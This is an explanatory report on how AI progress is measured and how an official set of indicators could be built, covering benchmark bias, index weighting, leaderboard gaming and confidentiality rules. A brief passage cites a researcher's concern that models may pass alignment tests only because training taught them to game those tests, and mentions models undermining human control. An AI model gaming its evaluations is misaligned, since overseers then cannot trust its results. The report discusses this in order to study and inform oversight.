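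Record scores tend to overstate ability, because every score includes some random error and the highest score is often one that error has raised. If many models had the same ability and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score among five models would be about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best among 50 about 4.5 points too high. Testing more models can therefore raise the record slightly even if ability has not improved.

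#### Unreleased models

Public records leave out models that companies use only internally. Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's version of the capability index.

The delay between finishing a model and releasing it lowers the level of the public series but does not necessarily change its growth rate. If companies always released models four months after finishing them, the public series would show the right growth rate four months late. If the delay grew from two months to six over two years, the series would show only 20 months of progress in 24 months and understate growth by a sixth.

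METR changed its view of Anthropic's progress because of internal models. As thezvi points out, an analyst with only public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise normal. The newer internal models made that argument much harder to defend. Older unreleased models can also matter, because adding a strong model at the start of a series raises the starting point and so reduces the measured growth. METR identified an unreleased model from 2022, according to The Indian Express.

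#### Published rates that differ

The table compares rates for similar quantities that different samples produced.

| Quantity | One sample | Another sample |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of Anthropic's progress since October 2025, relative to before | 1.7 times, before METR added newer unreleased models | 1.9 times, with those models |
| The same measure, by developer | 1.9 times, Anthropic only | 1.4 times, all developers |
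| Yearly rise in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points, reasoning models | 6 points, other models |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 6-fold, models with the highest capability | 9-fold, models with the best algorithms |

The last row comes from Ho and colleagues. A company can set a capability record by using a lot of compute with ordinary algorithms, so a sample of record-setting models includes some that were not especially efficient. Choosing the most efficient models at each date gives a faster rate. Both samples are valid, but the ninefold figure describes the best algorithms rather than typical ones.

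A growth rate can depend on the starting date chosen. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. A rate measured from a year earlier would include the surge and be higher.

Different measures of AI progress can also show speed-ups of different sizes. Epoch AI reports a 90% acceleration on its own index and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, and dates the second to October 2024. A headline that "AI progress has nearly doubled in speed" would reflect only the larger figure.

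### How weights change a ranking

Suppose an index combines a mathematics test and a coding test. Model A scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in coding, and model B scores 70 and 66.

| Weights for mathematics and coding | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 70 | 68 |
| 40% and 60% | 66 | 67.6 |

A wins with equal weights and loses when coding counts for slightly more, although neither model has changed. The two models tie when mathematics has a weight of 44.4%:

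90w + 50(1 − w) = 70w + 66(1 − w), so w = 16/36 ≈ 0.444

Publishing the weight at which the lead changes would help readers more than giving the scores to another decimal place. If A led at every weight from 10% to 90%, the ranking would not depend on the weighting, but here it depends on a choice that experts could reasonably make either way.

The method of averaging can also change the ranking. With equal weights, the geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores, is √(90 × 50) ≈ 67.1 for A and √(70 × 66) ≈ 68.0 for B, so B ranks first.

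A test's influence on an average score can change even if its published weight stays the same. If the leading models all score between 94 and 96 in mathematics but between 40 and 70 in coding, differences in mathematics can shift an equally weighted average by at most 1 point, while differences in coding can shift it by up to 15. The ranking then depends almost entirely on coding. As older tests saturate, newer ones have more influence on the ranking.

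Adding similar tests also gives more weight to the skill they measure, as adding similar components does in a statistical index. If the publisher split the coding test into two equally difficult halves and weighted all three tests equally, A would score 63.3 and B 67.3.

### Averages that hide one ability

An index that averages ten abilities rises by 5 points whether every ability improves by 5 points or one goes from 10% to 60% while the other nine stay the same. If that one ability is hacking, the second case is much more urgent for a government, but the index alone doesn't show which case occurred.

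GPT-4.5 shows how an overall score can fail to reflect a commercially important ability. It scored 2.09 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, ahead of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet), at 1.97. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI had found its model worse than Claude at coding and regarded this as "a big disaster". This was his view of what OpenAI had concluded, not a test result, but it fits Claude's usual strength in coding. A company using the scale to choose a programming assistant could easily have picked the wrong one.

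The gap between open and closed models also appears to be wider for hacking than for general capabilities. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model on its cyber capabilities index in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. On its general index, Kimi K3 was only about four months behind in July. This comparison is loose because the models and dates differ. But a government that used the general gap to predict when anyone could download a given level of hacking ability would have expected it two or three months too early. Expecting it too late would leave too little time to fix vulnerable software.

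### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A test score is informative because developers normally get a high one by building a capable model. When customers, investors or governments reward the score itself, developers have a reason to look for easier ways to raise it.

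When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 on the Arena leaderboard, which put the model in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version optimised for conversation, as a note in Meta's announcement said, and not to the version people could download. When Arena added the downloadable version, it came 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its own rules.

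Developers could also raise their published scores by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and the random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 20 points too strong on average. That is about half of the 39-point lead that the top American model held over the top Chinese one in March 2026.

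Neither practice requires cheating by copying answers. People did prefer the experimental version's replies, but it was a mistake to treat their votes as evidence about a different model.

Other indicators are open to the same pressure. According to Xataka, Epoch AI accepts that developers can tune models for particular tests without an equal improvement in real work. Such tuning would make Epoch AI's estimate of falling prices too steep. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan cited Goodhart's law when he objected to limits on pretraining loss, as a warning about what companies might do rather than a report of what they had done.

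### Extra figures that reveal these errors

Most of these errors are easy to detect if the publisher adds one or two figures to the headline.

| Error | Direction of bias | Extra figure that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating training compute as capability | Understates models with efficient algorithms, extensive reinforcement learning, a strong teacher or a large inference budget | Capability score at a stated inference budget, with compute for each stage of training |
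| Applying one price trend to every task | Overstates future savings on old levels of performance and understates them on new ones | Separate rates by benchmark and by age of the performance level |
| Treating the record as typical | Overstates ordinary models, and slightly overstates the best one | Average score and number of models tested |
| Counting only released models | Understates the current frontier, and understates growth if release delays lengthen | Scores of internal models and the dates when their training ended |
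| Relying on one set of weights | Can favour any model whose strengths match the weights | Range of weights over which the leader stays ahead |
| Averaging uneven abilities | Hides a sudden gain or a serious weakness | Separate scores for abilities such as hacking and coding |
| Rewarding a published score | Overstates ability | Score of the released version on a new or private test, and the number of variants the developer tried |

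## How an official set of headline indicators could be built

No government or international body appears to publish a regular series on training compute. Several publish capability figures, but most of these come from Epoch AI, Stanford HAI and other private sources. An official set of headline indicators would need data the publisher could check, and rules to stop companies and ministers from influencing what it published and when. Statistics offices already follow such rules for inflation and unemployment.

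### What official bodies publish now

The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to producing a series of its own. In February 2024, techUK reported that the institute would not publish its detailed results or methods, to avoid the risk of manipulation. The institute at first shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends in its own tests. By then it had evaluated more than 30 models.

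AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber security tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. The department described the report as "becoming a regular publication", which is a weaker commitment than a fixed publication date.

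The AI Security Institute has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber abilities, and it could repeat this measurement on a schedule. It found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, comes out about once a year, with shorter updates in between. Its writers review published research and do not run tests. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members and a mandate to report every year, as Minkara explains. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July, and the panel plans briefs on specific subjects between annual reports.

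Many of the panel's figures trace back to Epoch AI. The panel adapted its chart of three benchmarks from Epoch AI's data. It took its counts of notable models from Stanford HAI, which gets its data on models from Epoch AI. Its national shares of computing power come from a paper that Epoch AI staff co-wrote. In that paper, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. A country whose companies say little about their data centres would have a smaller share of the known computing power than of the real total.

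The panel's counts also show why official tables need notes. For 2025, they list 59 notable models from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. These add up to 107, but Stanford HAI also gives a total of 95. The sum may be higher because a model with developers in two countries counts once for each.

If Epoch AI corrected an estimate, Stanford's AI Index, the safety report and the UN report might all need corrections too. Readers who find similar numbers in all three may still think that three organisations have confirmed them independently.

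The Office for National Statistics' *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out a plan, last revised in September 2026, to estimate what AI contributes to the British economy. The account will follow the principles behind GDP, and the office states that the work so far is "not official statistics". One difficulty is deciding which country AI activity belongs to, for example when a British bank pays an American company for a model that runs in Ireland. Statisticians would have the same difficulty with a national series on training compute, since the developer, the data centre and the owner of the chips can all be in different countries.

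| Publication | Frequency | Regular series on compute or capability | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Trends Report | First edition December 2025, with more planned | Capability, if later editions repeat the same tests | The AI Security Institute's own tests |
| International AI Safety Report | About once a year, with updates | No | Published research, including private data |
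| UN scientific panel | Once a year, with briefs | No | Published research, including private data |
| AI account from the Office for National Statistics | In development | No, it covers the economy | National accounts |

The OECD's indicators are also official, but its cloud indicator counts places to rent chips and its capability indicator records experts' ratings. Outside government, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched three dashboards in June on AI's economic effects. Each has its own timetable, and the one on employment uses monthly payroll records. The lab's "Takeoff Tracker" sorts economic signals by how strongly they suggest that AI is transforming the economy. This is a useful way to present evidence of uneven quality.

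### What official statistics require

The UN's ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics date from 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under these principles, statistics offices should give everyone equal access to their figures, choose methods on scientific grounds and explain their sources. They may comment publicly when someone misuses a statistic. They must keep information about individual people and companies confidential and use it only for statistics.

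The UK's Code of Practice for Statistics sets out working rules based on similar ideas, grouped under trustworthiness, quality and value. A chief statistician, not a minister, decides what to publish and when. A separate regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, checks whether producers follow the code. Bodies outside the official system can adopt the code voluntarily, so a safety institute could start following it before any change in the law.

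Independence matters for wording as well as numbers. A recent executive order told American agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The government's testing body, CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Renaming the office need not affect its statistics, but if the definition of a series also changed, figures from before and after the order would no longer be comparable.

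#### A release calendar

Under the code, producers announce release dates in advance and normally publish at 9.30am. A minister therefore cannot hold back a bad figure until after an election. In 2017, the Office for National Statistics also stopped giving ministers early access to its figures. Early access to AI indicators could be worth money, because a poor result for a new Google or Microsoft model might move the company's share price.

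A release calendar would be awkward for a safety institute. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the Trends Report, explains that the institute gives its findings to developers so that they can improve their safeguards. This is a good reason to tell a company about a weakness before telling the public, but it does not justify showing the company its headline score early or letting it negotiate the release date.

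#### Methods and revisions

Producers of official statistics publish their methods and explain in advance how they handle revisions. An AI series would need to distinguish between revisions that come from new data, corrected mistakes and changed definitions. Keeping every earlier version lets readers see which figures officials had when they made a decision.

When a definition changes, the publisher should calculate both the old and new series for an overlapping period. If the old method gives a stock of 16 million H100-equivalents for one quarter and the new method gives 20 million, statisticians could join the two series by multiplying the older figures by 1.25. This assumes that the old method was too low by the same proportion throughout, which they should test on more than one quarter.

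Multiplication does not work for a capability index, because both its zero and its unit are arbitrary. The publisher needs at least two models with scores on both scales. If models that scored 130 and 150 on the old scale score 100 and 140 on the new one, the conversion is:

new score = 2 × old score − 160

In practice, statisticians would use many models and publish how badly the line fitted them.

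#### Rules for combined indicators

A 2008 handbook on composite indicators from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre divides the work into ten steps, from deciding what the indicator should describe to presenting the results. The steps in between include filling in missing data, putting measures on a common scale, choosing weights, testing how far the results depend on those choices, and breaking the total back down into its parts.

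Putting measures on a common scale can be misleading in a field that moves quickly, because new results can change the scores of older systems. One standard method gives the lowest value a score of 0 and the highest a score of 100, so values of 10, 20 and 30 become 0, 50 and 100. If a new system then reaches 110, the same three values become 0, 10 and 20, even though the older systems have not changed.

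The handbook's approach supports publishing subject scores beside any capability index. It is also a good reason not to combine compute and capability into one "AI progress" number. If companies bought more chips while models stayed the same, that number would rise, and readers could not tell why without separating its components.

### The Indicators of Global Climate Change as a model

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes its full assessments of climate science several years apart. Since 2023, a group led by Piers Forster of the University of Leeds has published yearly updates between them, called the Indicators of Global Climate Change. More than 60 scientists worked on the edition for 2024, which covers a short list of quantities, including greenhouse gas emissions, the Earth's energy imbalance, warming and the remaining carbon budget, meaning how much more carbon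 dioxide the world can emit before it is likely to pass a given temperature.

In each edition, the group follows the IPCC's methods as closely as it can, publishes its data and code, and explains any departure. It also separates what instruments measured from what scientists infer. The Earth's surface was 1.52°C warmer in 2024 than in the late nineteenth century, with a range of 1.39 to 1.65. The part due to human activity was 1.36°C, with a wider range of 1.1 to 1.7. An AI series could do the same by reporting a measured score in one row and the estimated contribution of better algorithms in another.

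The IPCC put the carbon budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. The first edition of the indicators put it at 250 billion tonnes from the start of 2023. The world emitted only about 120 billion tonnes in those three years, so roughly half of the fall came from new data and methods. A reader who saw only the two totals might have attributed the whole fall to emissions.

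AI has no equivalent of the IPCC's agreed methods, though the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel could help to create one. AI data are also harder to get than climate data. Many independent groups measure temperature, but a frontier model's developer may be the only one who knows its training compute. A yearly set of AI indicators would therefore depend on a few companies' cooperation or on the power to compel them to disclose data.

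### When only a few companies report

Statistics offices normally protect companies' individual figures by publishing only totals. This fails if a total covers very few companies, because one of them can subtract its own figure to estimate another's. Suppose three developers report 60, 35 and 3 units of training compute, and an office publishes the total of 98. The second company can subtract its own 35 and learn that the largest company used at most 63 units, only 5% more than the true figure.

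A common test, the p% rule, looks for this problem. With p set at 10, a total is safe only if the companies other than the largest two add up to at least 10% of the largest:

total − largest − second largest ≥ 10% × largest

Here the left side is 3 and the right side is 6, so the office cannot publish the total. If three more companies each reported 1 unit, the left side would rise to 6 and the total would just pass. The second company's best estimate would then be 66, or 10% too high.

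The rule assumes that each company knows only its own figure, but AI developers often rent computing power from one another. If the company with 3 units also ran the data centres of the company with 35, it could subtract 38 from the total and find the remaining 60 exactly. Statisticians would have to treat the two as a single respondent, and the total would fail the rule by a wider margin.

An office that withholds one figure may also have to withhold or blur another, so that nobody can work out the first by subtraction. For example, if it withheld an American total of 98 but published a world total of 120 and a total of 22 for all other countries, anyone could recover the American figure. The US Geological Survey has a similar problem with minerals that few companies mine, and marks the entries it withholds with a "W".

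The size of the year's largest training run is the most interesting figure and the hardest to keep confidential. The run always belongs to one company, so adding up figures from several companies cannot conceal it. The office has three main remedies.

#### Ranges

An office can publish a range instead of an exact total. If it announced that the three companies had used between 50 and 100 units, the second company could subtract its own 35 and learn only that the other two had used between 15 and 65. A range of 90 to 100 would protect the largest company much less, because the same subtraction would give 55 to 65, which is within about 8% of the largest company's true figure.

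Tenfold bands work well for reporting the training compute of individual models. Reporting that two models exceeded 10^26 FLOP and none exceeded 10^27 would give the public much of the information it needs. But a model's training compute could be nine times that of another in the same band, and the published figures would not show the difference.

#### Delay

Because old figures reveal less about a company's current plans, a regulator could receive the exact number at once and an office could publish it a year later. But AI capabilities improve so quickly that year-old figures are of little use as a warning. Delayed publication therefore suits the historical record better than the headline indicators. A delay also does not override a legal promise of confidentiality, so either companies would have to agree to later publication when they supplied the data, or lawmakers would have to provide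 for it.

#### Consent

Companies can permit publication of their figures, but one company's permission may expose another's figure. If the largest of the three companies published its figure of 60, any reader could subtract it from the total of 98 and get 38, which is within 9% of the second company's 35. The smallest company could also subtract its own 3 and get exactly 35. An office would therefore need consent from every company whose figure the release might expose, including those that had not planned to publish anything.

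Companies should also give consent before they see the results, and for several releases at a time. Otherwise they could withdraw whenever a figure was unflattering, and readers would see only the favorable ones.

An official table also needs to explain its missing entries. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a useful rule from OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with the evaluator Apollo Research. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. An official table could likewise state for each missing entry whether the omitted company was likely to raise or lower the total.

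### Who should publish

A statistics office has the best rules for handling confidential data and the most experience with it. In the UK, it can also legally require businesses to answer its surveys. But the leading AI developers are headquartered abroad, and few statisticians know how to test a language model. An office could compile chip totals with its current skills, but it would need someone else to run capability tests.

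A safety institute has those skills but depends on access that others can withdraw. The British institute receives models under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In September 2026 the institute wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. According to news reports that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

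Losing access to models is a particular problem for a series that tracks the best model, because the top score stops rising without leaving an obvious gap, and readers may conclude that progress has slowed. The publisher would have to list, beside every result, the leading models it had not tested.

Regulators can demand data, and the European Commission already receives compute estimates for models above 10^25 FLOP. It could probably publish the number of notifications in each compute band without revealing any company's figure. But a company reporting to a regulator has a reason to choose the method that gives the lowest total, since more compute can bring more duties. The same company might answer a statistics office more candidly, because the office is not allowed to pass its answer on for enforcement. The office can still use the regulator's records.

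An international body could apply one definition everywhere. The UN panel has members from the United States, China and Russia, which helps its credibility. But its members serve in a personal capacity, the resolution that created it excludes military AI, and it has no power to demand company records.

A smaller group, such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), may be more practical. The UK coordinates the network, which consists of nine countries and the European Union, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members include the United States but not China. The network could agree on definitions and divide the testing, though a comparison of American and Chinese models would look more neutral if both countries had approved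 the method.

Dividing the work is probably best. A safety institute would run the tests, a regulator would collect compute figures, and a statistics office would combine them, protect the companies' confidential data and decide when to publish. This would cost more than giving everything to one body, but the people who need good relations with developers would not control the release.

Financial ties also affect evaluators' independence. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first evaluator with employee-level access, directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluation companies should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The same rule would suit any contractor that tested models for an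 official series.

### Current proposals

#### The Institute for Progress

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has made some of the most detailed recommendations on public information. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, divide what companies should share into five categories:

- the science of AI progress in general
- the ability of AI to automate particular research tasks
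- each company's progress in automating its research
- how companies manage the risks of that automation, including incidents
- the documents that set out how models should behave

They generally favor publication over private reports to government. They answer the trade-secret objection by arguing that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry-wide technical measures, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. They would still keep some recent breakthroughs secret. Publication would also revive an earlier practice, as when OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020.

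Fist and colleagues want legal mandates to cover risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents on model behaviour, but they would not make companies publish technical data. They discuss the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, under which developers would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

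This division protects companies from a burdensome rule but makes it hard to build a reliable series. If four companies volunteer figures one year and three do so the next, the total may fall even though all four are using more compute. A possible compromise is to require companies to report a few numbers confidentially and to publish only ranges and totals. If rivals already know the industry-wide figures, as some argue, publishing the totals would do little commercial harm.

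#### METR

METR has a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks, the danger that people could become unable to direct or stop AI systems. Earlier, in March 2025, it advised the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research and how much they relied on AI. It also wanted officials to be ready, if circumstances justified it, to require companies to report training runs and deployments above a certain scale.

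The writers closest to this work think good standards depend on publication. Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), worries that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying", because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or disprove. Cotra adds that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on alignment tests only because training taught them to game the tests.

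Outside evaluators cannot easily supply the missing evidence. In the forum post *Total research transparency would be nice*, someone who had spent months negotiating a public account of these risks complains that evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. An official release with fixed contents would avoid that negotiation for the figures it covers. But Cotra's point is a good reason not to include a single "safety score". Researchers do not yet broadly accept any measure of loss of control that a statistics office could standardise.

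#### The UK's autumn plans

In October 2026, the British government announced several measures that could help, though none would create a public series. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that ministers will amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Narayan also suggested that the UK could build on its history of chip design to develop AI verification, including ways to check that AI systems follow rules and standards. Such methods might eventually confirm a company's compute figures without revealing its models.

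The UK and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security the same month. The two governments will work on compatible security standards, exchange methods for evaluating models and explore coordinated tests, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The UK also plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

These standards concern how companies keep AI secure, and a company could meet all of them and still count FLOP differently from other companies. But the same officials could add a short measurement standard that specified what counts as training compute, which number format to use for chips and what a test report must contain. Two countries could adopt it without waiting for ISO, and others could join later.

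### A specimen set

The table below is an illustration, not an existing publication or a government's plan. It has seven indicators. It omits an overall AI score for the reasons given above, a ranking of countries because that could encourage a race, and pretraining loss because companies do not yet measure it on a shared text.

Four of the indicators could start with data that already exist. A first release might have given a world stock of about 17 million H100-equivalents, a top capability score of 174, an open-weight gap of four to seven months and a software time horizon from METR's new tasks. These figures have different dates, so the release would have to print the date beside each one. The figures on training runs, research compute and AI's share of research would need company records, and a publisher could label them "in development" until auditors had checked two or three rounds.

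Different rows can follow different timetables. Chip makers report revenue every quarter, but an audit of research compute may take months. A new frontier model can also appear the day after the publisher releases the indicators. The publisher should avoid issuing an extra figure each time this happens, because companies would then in effect set the publication schedule.

**Illustrative set of headline indicators**

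| Indicator and definition | Unit | Source | Frequency | Uncertainty | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs: models completed in the past year, counting pretraining, post-training and private synthetic data | Number of models in each tenfold band above 10^24 FLOP | Confidential company reports to a regulator | Every six months | Number of models whose 30% margin crosses the edge of a band | Leaves out teacher models, so understates the compute behind distilled ones |
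| AI chips: world stock, weighted by 16-bit speed | H100-equivalents | Sales data and company accounts, with power supply as a check | Quarterly | 90% range across plausible prices and mixes of chips | Overstates chips in use when some have failed or are in storage |
| Best capability score: highest score of any released model, with separate scores by subject | Index points | Tests by a safety institute and independent groups | Quarterly | 90% interval, with a list of leading models not tested | Favours skills that software can grade, and misses unreleased models |
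| Software time horizon: length of task that the best released model completes 50% and 80% of the time | Hours of human work | METR or a safety institute using the same tasks | Every six months | 95% interval, or "above" the longest length the tasks can measure | Overstates ability on messy work that is hard to grade |
| Open-weight gap in cyber: time since a closed model first matched the best open-weight model | Months | Tests by a safety institute | Every six months | Range across different cyber tests | Understates the gap if testers lack access to some closed models |
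| Research compute by use: shares for capabilities, safety and disputed categories | Percentage of research chip-hours | Company logs, with an audited sample | Yearly | Range from the narrowest to the broadest definition of safety, plus labelling errors | Misses safety research that depends on people more than chips |
| Research completed by AI: work that AI finishes without human help, as a share of all research work | Percentage of estimated human hours | Company logs, with an audited sample | Every six months | Range from counting every unclear result as a failure to counting every one as a success | Rises when researchers give AI extra tasks that no person would have done |
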